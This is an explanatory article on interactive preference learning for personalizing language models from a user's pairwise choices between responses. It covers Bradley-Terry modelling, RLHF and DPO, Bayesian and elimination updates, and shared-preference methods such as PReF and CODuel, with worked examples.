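# Interactive preference learning from repeated comparisons of a model's responses

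## One user, two responses, repeated choices

Interactive preference learning adapts a language model, or at least its answer, to one user. A system shows the user two responses to the same request, records which one they prefer, updates its estimate of their preferences, and repeats. Most other methods that train or steer models with human comparisons pool the comparisons of many people to produce one model for everyone.

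Suppose a user asks a chat model to explain compound interest and receives two answers. One is a two-sentence definition, and the other works through a savings account year by year in five paragraphs. The user picks the short one. They may prefer short answers, or they may not care for worked examples, and one choice isn't enough to tell which. So the system next offers two short answers, only one of which contains a worked example. If the user had picked the long answer, the second pair might have been two long answers, one using figures and the other an analogy. After a few more choices, the system has some basis for deciding how to answer the same user's question about mortgages.

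The user's request is the *prompt*, and the two answers on the screen form a *response pair*. Researchers call the model a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Adapting the model means shifting those probabilities toward responses that suit the user, or choosing such responses from those the model produces. This requires a measure of how well a response suits the user, usually a *reward function*, r, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for better responses. The system can't observe this function directly, so it has to infer it from the user's choices.

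Many of the methods give the reward function a simple form. They describe each response by a list of features and the user by a *preference vector*, a list of weights saying how much the user values each feature. The reward is each feature multiplied by its weight, all added up. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, build their method PReF on this sum, and Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, use the same formula with weights between −1 for dislike and 1 for liking. Take two features for the compound-interest answers, brevity and worked examples, each scored 0 or 1. A user with a weight of 3 on brevity and 1 on worked examples gives the short definition a reward of 3 and the long answer a reward of 1. (The weights are invented for illustration, and so are the readable features. Real systems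 often use dozens of numbers that a program computes from the text, and few of those numbers correspond to anything a person could name.)

### From scores to choices

People do not always pick the response that suits them better. They misread, or the two are close, or they are in a hurry. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

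P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A score gap of 2, as between the two answers on compound interest, gives about an 88% chance of picking the higher-scoring answer, so this user would pick the long answer roughly one time in eight. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 4 gives about 98%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both doesn't change its result, so under this model no number of comparisons can reveal whether the user finds both responses excellent or both poor.

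### The loop

Published systems differ a good deal in their parts, but the same five steps recur.

1. The system produces candidates. In UserAlign, the method that Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) present in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, the model writes a pool of 20 responses to a text prompt, or 40 pictures for an image prompt. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, start instead from six tutor personas, each a standing instruction to the model (a rigorous prover, a patient step-by-step coach), and generate only the two answers that they will show.
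2. It selects a pair. A random draw would do, but the earlier answers usually make some pairs more informative than others.
3. The user chooses, and the system stores the prompt, the two responses and the choice.
4. The system updates its estimate of the user's preferences, typically by looking for weights under which the recorded choices are probable.
5. It changes its output or asks again. UserAlign stops when no other response in the pool could plausibly beat the current favourite by more than a set margin, and returns the favourite. In the tutoring sessions of Puech and colleagues every new question brings one comparison, 24 in all, so the two answers on the screen are already the adapted output.

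The method is interactive because the fourth step feeds back into the others. If someone gathered all the choices on pairs fixed in advance and only then fitted the weights, the formula would be the same, but earlier choices could not influence later pairs.

### Origins

The statistics of paired comparisons are much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented their model in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. It suits cases where people can compare two items more easily than they can rank them all. A wine drinker who could not rank thirty bottles can still say which of two tastes better, and the model recovers a ranking from many such answers. Chess ratings use the same arithmetic.

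The idea of repeated decisions came from work on search engines. In 2009, Yue and Joachims proposed a way for a search engine to learn during use, from comparisons inferred from users' behaviour, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a player must keep choosing among machines and learns only about those they try. In the dueling version, the player tries two options at a time and, according to Yue, Broder and colleagues in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, receives only noisy feedback on which was better, not a score for either. In this theory, *regret* is the total loss in quality from showing options worse than the best one available.

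Robotics researchers studied how to choose which comparisons to show a person. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) kept a set of possible reward functions for an autonomous car and picked each comparison so that the answer would rule out as much of the set as possible. They used comparisons because few people can demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or steer a many-jointed robot arm by hand, and it is also hard to say how much numerical reward a movement deserves.

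In the same year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train neural networks. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and marked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward function to these judgments with the Bradley-Terry formula while the agent trained to maximise it, and drew new clips from the agent's latest behaviour. They modified the formula to assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make slips even when one clip is clearly better. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The loop is nearly the one described above, but people used it to convey a task whose success viewers broadly agree on, rather than a personal taste such as a preference for short explanations.

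### RLHF, DPO and the pooled user

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applied this scheme to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers fitted a single reward function to all the comparisons. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to earn high reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model. The penalty matters because the reward function is reliable only on responses similar to those the contractors judged.

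Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the fact that, with the drift penalty in place, the best policy for any given reward function has an exact formula. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the policy before training, and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is a scaling term that depends on the prompt alone. It is awkward to compute, but both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. That leaves an expression for the chance of each recorded choice in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and training can maximise it directly. Each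 update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the policy ranks the pair wrongly. In its standard form DPO learns from a fixed dataset of comparisons.

Neither procedure, in this form, has a term for who made the choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the consequence with one user who wants a formal reply and another who wants a casual one. If contributors split evenly, the pooled choices are 50% for each style, and the fitted reward function gives both the same score. A half-formal reply can score just as well, although it is nobody's first choice. If 60% prefer the formal reply, its fitted score is about 0.4 higher, and training for high reward makes the model more formal for the other 40% as well.

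How much this matters depends on how far people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, which makes it hard to tell carelessness from a difference in taste. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, where 20 people judged the same 600 pairs of model-generated phone screens. On average, two participants picked the same screen 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Thirteen of the participants later returned to the most divisive pairs, explained their choices, and could change them. They kept 93% of their choices. This figure probably overstates their consistency because they could see what they had chosen before, but random clicking would not produce it. The study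 does not show whether people differ as much over text as over screen designs.

Pooling still has much to recommend it. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the choices of four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy was 70% on the fifth group, only slightly below the 72% on the groups used for fitting. People want many of the same things from an assistant, such as doing what they asked and not making things up. But two contractors also agree with each other about 72% of the time, so the reward functions predicted a person's choice about as well as a colleague's choice would have. Such predictions can miss differences between users. In an example from Guan and colleagues, two users ask about gene editing. One wants clinical figures and the uncertainty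 about off-target effects, while the other wants to hear that it works like a smart eraser for mistakes in DNA. An answer could be accurate and harmless for both users and still serve one of them badly.

Running RLHF separately for each user would preserve such differences, but Shenfeld and colleagues say it would require thousands of comparisons per person, as well as training and storing a model for each. PReF needs only 10 to 20 comparisons per person because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and estimates only a short preference vector.

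### One prompt or many

In both UserAlign and PReF, a user compares responses, but the two methods have different goals. UserAlign tries to find the best response to one prompt. If a user asks what to cook for dinner, the model writes 20 suggestions, and the user's comparisons are used to find the one they like most. The system can stop once it has identified that suggestion, even if it has learned little else about the user's tastes. Pădurean and colleagues therefore judge a result by the number of questions it took and by its *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the user prefers the selected response to a baseline (here the model's default answer to the same prompt). The procedure starts over for each new prompt, without using earlier comparisons.

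The other aim is to learn preferences that carry over to prompts the user has not yet written. PReF estimates the preference vector once and then applies it to whatever comes. Peng and colleagues, who contrast their own work with UserAlign on exactly this point, put a new user through eight comparisons in two or three minutes and afterwards use the result to rank interface designs for requests that played no part in the questioning. Puech and colleagues learn across the questions of a single tutoring session, where each choice helps with the next question. Since the student is reading both answers in order to learn something, they count the regret from every pair shown. (Their students are *simulated users*: a language model, given a written profile, makes the choices.)

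Asking a user for eight comparisons is easier to justify if they improve a year of answers rather than one dinner suggestion. That requires preferences to transfer from one prompt to another, and some seem to transfer better than others. Peng and colleagues divided the prompts in half and compared how participants explained their choices in each half. The balance a person struck between readability and polish was very stable (a correlation of 0.92), while their leaning towards light or dark colours was less so (0.53, with only about seven people providing enough data). Guan and colleagues add that one user may want a professional tone in a technical discussion and an empathetic one in casual talk, and that most existing work still treats explicit preferences as constant.

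A fixed preference vector can account for some of this variation if the features depend on the prompt. Puech and colleagues include a score for how well each teaching style fits the question. A student with fixed weights can then prefer a proof when asking for a definition and numbered steps when asking for a calculation.

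## How choices become an estimate of what a user prefers

In compact form, the weighted sum that scores a response for one user is

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is the list of features, θ is the preference vector, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. The system can compute φ for any response, so only θ has to come from the user's choices.

Some systems use named features. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to list ten features that matter when people choose news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. In one of UserAlign's tests, GPT-4o scored dinner suggestions from −1 to 1 on how spicy and how plant-based they were. The other UserAlign tests use an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes so that similar items get similar lists. The list has 64 numbers for a text and 512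 for a picture. A feature can also be the output of another scoring model. PReF learns its scores from other people's comparisons, while in *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use 16 to 29 standard quality scores, depending on the task.

UserAlign estimates 64 weights from ten or twenty answers, but it only has to rank 20 responses to one prompt. The differences among 20 points span at most 19 dimensions, and the part of θ outside that span has no effect on which response wins.

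### Each comparison is one data point

Let z be the features of the first response minus the features of the second. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

P(user picks the first response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · z))

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of measurements. Puech and colleagues note that each comparison is one observation, with z as the measurements and the user's choice as the outcome.

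Whatever the two responses share drops out of z. If both are equally brief, the user's choice gives no direct information about brevity, however many such pairs the user compares. Shen and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons directly inform the estimate only along directions in which the pairs differ. The number of choices alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a system has learned.

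The scale of the weights is also ambiguous. A user with θ = (2, 0) picks the response that scores one point higher on the first feature 88% of the time, and a user with θ = (4, 0) does so 98% of the time. The second user may have a stronger taste or may click more carefully, and the choices alone don't show which. Shen and colleagues therefore require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and estimate the user's consistency as a separate number, the temperature. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, put the same restriction on the weights in their method AMPLe. This makes the weights easy to read as priorities, but they can't represent dislike. The lowest possible humour weight is zero, so a user who hates jokes can't be distinguished from one who doesn't care about them, unless the features include something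 like seriousness.

### Finding the most probable weights

The most direct estimate is the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Each choice adds a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice, and the system searches for the θ with the smallest total loss. The total loss is a convex function of θ, so any local minimum the search finds is also a global minimum.

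With only a few answers, there may be no smallest total. Suppose the features are brevity and formality, and the user has made one choice, taking the briefer of two equally formal responses, so z = (1, 0). A brevity weight of 1 gives this choice a probability of 73%, a weight of 5 gives 99%, and a larger weight always fits a little better. The same happens whenever some θ agrees with every answer so far, which is normal in the first rounds.

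Pădurean and colleagues deal with this by capping the length of θ at 3 in their experiments. With the cap alone, the estimate after that one choice is (3, 0), which gives a 95% chance that the user would take the briefer response again. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one choice. The more common remedy is *regularization*, which adds a penalty for large weights. With a penalty of half the squared length of θ, the estimate is (0.40, 0) and the chance is 60%. The cap is enough for UserAlign because it uses the estimate mainly to pick a favourite from the pool, and doubling every weight doesn't change which response comes first. A system that relied on the probabilities themselves would need the penalty.

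### Keeping several possible users in play

Bayesian updating keeps a degree of belief in every candidate θ, because a single best θ doesn't show how many others fit the answers nearly as well. It starts from a *prior*, multiplies the belief in each θ by the probability that a user with that θ would have given the observed answer, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next answer.

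Suppose there are only three kinds of user. User A likes brief responses and has θ = (2, 0), user B likes formal ones and has θ = (0, 2), and user C dislikes brief ones and has θ = (−2, 0). Before the user makes any choices, all three kinds are equally likely.

The responses in the first pair differ only in brevity, so z = (1, 0), and the user picks the first, briefer one. The probability of this choice is 0.88 under A, 0.50 under B and 0.12 under C. Dividing these by their sum, 1.5, gives beliefs of 0.59 in A, 0.33 in B and 0.08 in C. In the second pair, the first response is briefer and the second is more formal, so z = (1, −1). The user again picks the first, which has a probability of 0.88 under A and 0.12 under both B and C. The beliefs move to 0.91 in A, 0.07 in B and 0.02 in C.

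Real users vary more than the three types above, and when θ can take any value, the posterior has no simple formula, so systems have to approximate it. OPEN, which Handa and colleagues built in 2024, uses a particle filter. GPT-4 ranks the ten features by importance, and OPEN gives each weight a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a wider spread for features that GPT-4 ranked higher. The ranking therefore affects how much a weight can vary between people, but not whether they are assumed to like or dislike the feature. OPEN then draws a large sample of possible preference vectors, which the researchers call personas. After each answer, it calculates how probable that answer was under each persona and uses the probability as the persona's new importance. It then fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the reweighted personas and draws a fresh sample from it. Without this last step,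 a handful of personas would soon have nearly all the importance. However, a Gaussian has only one peak, so if the evidence were evenly split between users A and C, it would be centred between them, on somebody indifferent to brevity.

Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features, turned the rankings into weights, and used these to predict which of two *New York Times* articles each participant would rather read. The weights that OPEN had learned from choices predicted better, perhaps because people know what they care about but not how much more they care about one thing than another. GPT-4, reading the questions and answers directly, also predicted less well than OPEN's linear model, though a result from a 2024 model is weak evidence of how a current one would do.

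Shen and colleagues tested how much a full posterior adds to a single estimate. They set the mix of a group of specialised models using either the posterior's average weights or maximum-likelihood weights. The Bayesian weights varied less across different samples of 100 comparisons or fewer from the same simulated user, but the simulated users often preferred the outputs of the maximum-likelihood mix. A prior that favours equal weights reduces random variation, but it probably also understates some real preferences. The posterior also provides a measure of uncertainty. In simulations where users followed the method's own assumptions, ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons. This shows that the calculation works, but it doesn't test how well the ranges would hold for people.

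### Ruling users out

Elimination treats every answer as reliable. If the user picks the first response, the system discards every θ that gives the second one a higher score. Each answer cuts the space of possible users in two along the line (or, with more features, the plane) where θ · z = 0, and the system discards one side. With the answers above, the first choice eliminates C. B scores the two responses in that comparison equally, so it remains until the second choice eliminates it, leaving only A.

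UserAlign uses elimination because the cautious alternative is slow. Pădurean and colleagues first derived a set of plausible preference vectors that allows for mistakes. A vector stays in this set unless its total loss exceeds the best vector's by more than a tolerance, which is large enough to keep the true θ in the set with 95% probability. Under their formula, with two features and the cap of 3, no vector can leave the set before the 24th answer, even one that contradicts every choice. They therefore intersected this set with the one that elimination leaves. They argue that people usually have clear and stable preferences in a short session on one task, so treating their feedback as noise-free is realistic.

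In the three-user example, a type-A user has a 12% chance of clicking on the wrong response in either pair. This is what follows from the same two pairs, with and without a slip:

| Type-A user's clicks | Belief in A, B and C | Left after elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | A |
| Mistake on the first pair | 0.39, 0.22, 0.39 | Nobody |
| Mistake on the second pair | 0.16, 0.68, 0.16 | B |

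A mistake on the second pair also shifts the Bayesian estimate in the wrong direction, but later answers can correct it. If the user answers two more pairs like these correctly, the estimated probability of A rises to 0.75. Elimination has already removed A permanently. Over ten comparisons with the same 12% risk, the chance of at least one mistake is 72%.

An empty set at least shows that something went wrong, and UserAlign then uses the maximum-likelihood estimate from all the answers. But UserAlign allows any θ within its cap, so there is often one that fits a record containing a mistake. After a mistake on the first pair, for example, the two clicks would be consistent with a user who dislikes both brevity and formality, so the mistake would go undetected.

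Elimination can partly tolerate mistaken choices. People make mistakes most often when two responses are nearly tied for them, and in that case the cut passes close to their true θ. The mistake eliminates the true vector, but nearby vectors survive, and these may well lead to the same favourite from a pool of 20. That is good enough for a one-off choice such as tonight's dinner, but less so for a system that will keep the estimate and use it for months.

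### Discounting instead of discarding

AMPLe's update lies between the other two. It multiplies the belief in each candidate that agrees with the user's answer by 1 − γ, and the belief in each candidate that disagrees by γ, where γ is between 0 and 0.5. Setting γ to 0 gives elimination. Setting it to 0.12 would reproduce the Bayesian beliefs in the three-user example, where every candidate either scores the responses equally or separates them by exactly 2 points.

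Ordinary Bayesian updating and AMPLe treat candidates differently when their gaps differ in size. In ordinary Bayesian updating, a candidate with a wide gap in favour of the chosen response gains more than one with a narrow gap. Oh and colleagues show how this can go wrong when the formula assumes more noise than the user actually produces. In their example, the user never makes mistakes and has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the pairs test only the first feature, and the user always picks the response that scores higher on it. A first weight of 0.1 is enough to explain these answers, but if the formula assumes a fairly careless user, a weight of 1 makes each of them more probable. The answers to a second, rarer kind of pair show that the first weight must be below 0.2. But if the first kind outnumbers the second by 19 to 1 or more, the estimate still moves towards weights of 1 and 0,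 and more answers in the same proportion make it settle there. AMPLe ignores the size of the gap, so every first weight below 0.2 fits all the answers equally well and any weight above that is penalised.

The example depends on fixing the assumed noise at the wrong level. Another way to address the problem is to estimate the noise along with the weights, as Shen and colleagues do with their temperature. Ignoring gap sizes also discards evidence, since under the Bradley-Terry model, how often a user chooses one response over another depends on how strongly they prefer it.

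Both effects appear in tests by Oh and colleagues, who simulated users whose answers on a summarisation task were wrong about 20% of the time. With randomly chosen pairs, the ordinary update's estimate mispredicted 14% of choices after 10 answers, compared with 22% for AMPLe's. After 100 answers, AMPLe's error was lower, at 8% compared with 12%. When the system chose the pairs actively, AMPLe's error was already lower after 10 answers, at 9% compared with 24%. Its advantage in a short session therefore depends on how the pairs are chosen. The proof that AMPLe approaches the true weights also requires γ to exceed the user's error rate on every pair in the pool, and that rate is close to 50% when two responses are nearly tied.

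### Errors that more answers don't remove

All these updates assume that φ contains what the user cares about. Suppose a user values brevity and humour equally, with a weight of 2 on each, but the system measures only brevity. The two responses in each pair differ by one point on both qualities, and the briefer one happens to be the funnier one half the time. The user picks the briefer response 98% of the time when it is also funnier and 50% of the time when it isn't, or 74% overall. The best-fitting brevity weight is then 1.05. More answers will reduce the uncertainty around that estimate without bringing it closer to the true weight of 2, and the system will still treat the effect of humour as random error in the user's choices.

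A missing feature causes more trouble when it correlates with a measured one. In the compound-interest example at the start, the long answer contained a worked example. If all long answers did, the system could not tell a user who wanted worked examples from one who wanted length. It would start padding its answers, and the error would show only when it produced a long answer without a worked example. Embeddings make missing features less likely because they capture more of the text, but they were not designed around any one user's tastes, and they add weights to estimate. Handa and colleagues list the fixed feature set as a limitation of OPEN and suggest letting the system propose new features when its uncertainty grows.

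Even with the right features, a choice doesn't reveal the user's reason for it. The first pair in the compound-interest example compares a brief, informal response with a long, formal one, so the formula depends only on the brevity weight minus the formality weight. Users with brevity and formality weights of (2, 0), (0, −2) and (1, −1) would all pick the brief response 88% of the time, and repeating the pair would never separate them. A pair that differs only in brevity would separate them, at least to a degree, so the system can resolve this kind of ambiguity if it can find or write a suitable pair.

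A linear score also limits the preferences it can represent. If brevity has a positive weight, the shortest response scores highest, other things being equal. Representing a preference for three paragraphs over one or ten requires a feature such as distance from three paragraphs. Similarly, if the features describe only the response and not the question, a single θ cannot rank a proof above numbered steps for some questions but not others.

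Puech and colleagues avoid this by having another model score how well each teaching style fits the question. Their other six features mark which tutor persona wrote the answer, and the weights on these features represent how much the student likes each persona, regardless of the question. But each student has only one weight for the model's score, so the method can't represent a student who follows the score when it is high for proofs but ignores it when it is high for analogies.

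They also measured how much these features could reduce regret. For each simulated student, they searched in hindsight for the θ that would have led to the lowest regret over the whole session. Their method, which had to learn θ during the session, removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret of random pairs, or 54–57% of what the hindsight θ removed. The hindsight θ still left roughly a fifth of that regret. Some of this remainder comes from the simulated students' inconsistency when the order of the two answers changed, and the rest is variation in taste that no fixed weighting of these seven features can capture.

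### When Bradley-Terry is false

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each response has a single score for the user, whichever response it is compared with. The odds for A against B and for B against C therefore determine the odds for A against C. If a user prefers B to A at odds of 3 to 1, and C to B at 3 to 1, then under the model they must prefer C to A at 9 to 1.

People's choices may not fit a model that gives each answer a single score. Suppose answers A, B and C are increasingly long and thorough, and a user tends to choose the more thorough of two answers unless it is much longer. The user may then choose B over A, C over B, and A over C, each 75% of the time, which is a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

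*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases the usual fitting procedure converges on the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the three pairs in the cycle appear equally often, all three answers get the same score and every prediction is 50%. If the system shows only A with B and B with C, it will predict that the user prefers C to A 90% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

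In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues compared choices that obeyed the Bradley-Terry model with choices they had altered so that no set of scores could match them. As the data grew from 128 comparisons to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the choices that obeyed the model. For the altered choices, the error was still 6.6 points, down from 10.2, even though the fitted scores kept getting closer to the best that any Bradley-Terry model could do. A single user will never answer that many questions, and in a session of ten or twenty, sampling error may well matter more than error from the model being wrong.

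Even in short sessions, it is a concern that the estimate can depend on which pairs the user sees. Pukdee and colleagues assume in their analysis that comparisons come from a fixed source, but an interactive system chooses them as it goes. If a user's choices don't fit the model, two systems that show that user different pairs can arrive at different preference vectors, even if each fits its own data as well as possible.

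## How data from other users reduces the number of questions

The methods in the previous section start with features and learn only the weights. An ordinary reward model for one person is a neural network that has to learn both from the same few clicks. For example, it has to learn what formality looks like in text as well as whether this user likes it.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, a reward model that learned from one user's answers alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full accuracy. With 40 answers or fewer, it did best when they trained only the network's final layer, since a whole network trained on so few examples tends to memorise them.

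A system can learn to recognise a formal reply from other people's comparisons, because the task is the same for every user. If tastes also differ along only a few dimensions, the system can learn those dimensions from earlier users and ask a new user only where they stand on each. PReF assumes this, and Shenfeld and colleagues cite a psychological study that described people's taste in music with five factors.

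### Shared dimensions in a table of choices

PReF begins with a table that has a row for every user and a column for every response pair. Each cell records which response the user picked, or stays empty if they never saw the pair. Behind the choices are the score gaps that the Bradley-Terry model turns into probabilities. The three invented users of the previous section had weights on brevity and formality of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0). On three pairs, their gaps (first response minus second) are:

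| User | Pair 1: briefer or longer | Pair 2: briefer or more formal | Pair 3: more or less formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, likes brevity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B, likes formality | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| C, dislikes brevity | −2 | −2 | 0 |

In every row, the second number is the first minus the third. Somebody who had never heard of brevity or formality could notice this and predict a fourth user's gap on pair 2 from the other two. The pattern exists because two weights per user and two numbers per pair generate the whole table. Recovering these smaller sets of numbers from the large table is *matrix factorization*. In symbols,

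P = σ(ΛᵀΦ)

where P holds the probability of each choice, Λ the preference vector of each user, Φ the feature differences of each pair, and σ is the logistic function. The features here are *base rewards*, scoring functions that all users share and each user weights differently.

The saving grows with the size of the table. One of PReF's test datasets has 84 users and 100 pairs, or 8,400 cells. With eight base rewards, 1,472 numbers describe the whole table, eight for each user and eight for each pair.

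A real table contains single, noisy choices instead of gaps, and most of its cells may be empty. PReF therefore works in four steps.

1. It applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the table of choices. This standard technique breaks a table into simple patterns, each one a set of user weights multiplied by a set of pair values, and orders them by how much of the table they account for. PReF keeps the first J patterns as rough estimates of Λ and Φ.
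2. It trains a network to reproduce the pair values from the text. SVD supplies values only for pairs in the table, whereas the network can score any response to any prompt. Its J outputs are the base rewards.
3. It adjusts the network and the user weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large user weights.
4. For a new user, it leaves the network alone and fits only J weights, using the penalised logistic regression of the previous section on pairs about which it is most uncertain.

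The third step is the fragile one, because the total loss is convex only when the features are known. When the weights and features are both unknown, the formula multiplies two unknowns together, and the search can get stuck in many local minima. The answer also isn't unique, because doubling every base reward and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged. The SVD gives the search a sensible starting point, and the penalty fixes the scale. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds and found that results varied more between runs when they left out either the SVD or the penalty. Leaving out the SVD was especially harmful for new users.

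The base rewards may also be mixtures of traits. One reward could measure brevity plus formality and another brevity minus formality, and together they would predict as well as separate rewards for brevity and formality. To see what PReF had learned, Shenfeld and colleagues found the main directions of variation in its scores and asked GPT-4 to label each one from the responses at its two ends. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits the researchers had built into the data.

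### How many answers PReF saves

The users in these tests were all simulated. In Attributes, the dataset with 84 users, GPT-4o made each user's choices after it was told to prefer two traits, such as concise and humorous, from seven opposed pairs. Every user judged the same 100 response pairs. The other dataset builds on PRISM, a collection of real people's preferences among model responses. PRISM's participants did not judge the same pairs, so the researchers gave GPT-4o the profiles of about 1,500 of them and had it choose in their place, with 50 simulated participants per pair. The roughly 110,000 choices fill about 3% of the full table of participants and response pairs.

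PReF then had to predict new users' choices on new prompts. Five answers from a new user were enough for it to beat a single reward function fitted to everyone. It matched the one-user model with about 1/25 as many answers, or about 20 where that model needed 500. This ratio counts only the new user's answers. It leaves out the data used to learn the base rewards, which on Attributes was more than 5,000 choices by other simulated users.

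More base rewards can describe finer differences in taste, but each adds a weight to estimate from the new user's answers. On the PRISM data, with 40 answers per user, using more than six base rewards improved results only slightly. The SVD patterns also became much less important after about the sixth, so a developer could choose the number of base rewards from the table before questioning anyone new. It's unclear whether six would be enough for real people, because one model simulated all 1,500 participants and may have made them more alike than they are.

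A system could instead ask users to describe what they want. Each PRISM participant had written an instruction saying how a model should behave towards them. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Simulated participants judged these comparisons too, and their profiles contained the written instructions along with much else about the person.

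Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with two other methods that learn from many users. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes a new user's answers through a network that turns them into a vector, and the reward model takes this vector as an extra input. Nothing has to be fitted for the new user. PAL, by Chen and colleagues, places users and responses in the same space and scores a response by how close it lies to the user's point. Unlike a weighted sum, such a score can favour a middling length without a special feature. On the Attributes data, the results were:

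| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these percentages as AUC, but the caption labels them win rates. AUC measures how well the scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones, and random guessing would score 50%.

After five answers, PReF and VPL perform about equally well, given margins of error of nearly two points. VPL improves little with more answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues think its network does not make good use of many examples at once. PReF's lead comes from its developers' own test, on data they generated from a few opposed traits, which is close to what PReF assumes about people. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), by other researchers, compared the same three methods on XRec, a task that scores generated text by its overlap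 with a reference text. VPL did best, so the ranking seems to depend on the task.

A shared reward model can also take a written description of the user as input. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a short summary of each user and another to score responses using that summary. It reports a 25% improvement over the best earlier personalized reward model on new users and topics. A user can also read such a summary more easily than six unnamed weights.

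### Learning which preferences are common

PReF learns what to measure from earlier users' data, but not how common each preference is. Its penalty pulls every new user's weights towards zero, even if nearly all earlier users liked brief answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticises PReF and similar methods for this, and for producing a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty.

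A prior based on earlier users can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose 80% of them were type A, 10% type B and 10% type C. If a new user picks the briefer response in pair 1, the belief in A rises to 0.92. With equal starting beliefs, that took two answers. The same prior makes a type-C user harder to identify. After they pick the longer response, the belief in A (0.41) is still slightly higher than the belief in C (0.38), whereas with equal starting beliefs the belief in C would have been 0.59.

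CODuel, the method that Puech and colleagues tested on tutoring sessions, builds a prior of this kind. After each completed session, it fits a mixture of Gaussians to the preference vectors of all students so far. The centre of each Gaussian represents a recurring pattern of preferences, and the spread represents how much students vary around it. One extra component is broad and centred on zero, to allow for students unlike any before. After n sessions, this component still has at least 20/(20 + n) of the total weight, which means at least half after 20 sessions and at least a tenth after 180.

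The estimate for a new student starts from this mixture. Each choice the student makes updates the estimate within every component and shifts weight towards the components that predicted the choice well. CODuel uses the result to select the next two answers, also considering how informative the student's choice between them would be. It also uses completed sessions to learn a correction to the scores for how well each teaching style fits a question, because the model that supplies those scores may identify some needs more accurately than others.

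Puech and colleagues built a benchmark, TutorDuel, to measure how much sharing data between users helps. The 24 questions in a session cover four topics and ask for definitions, calculations or reasons. For each question, the model that plays the student judges every pair of teaching styles 16 times, covering both display orders and both ways of labelling the answers A and B. The benchmark converts each pair's judgments into a probability, stores it, and uses the same stored probabilities to generate the students' clicks for all methods.

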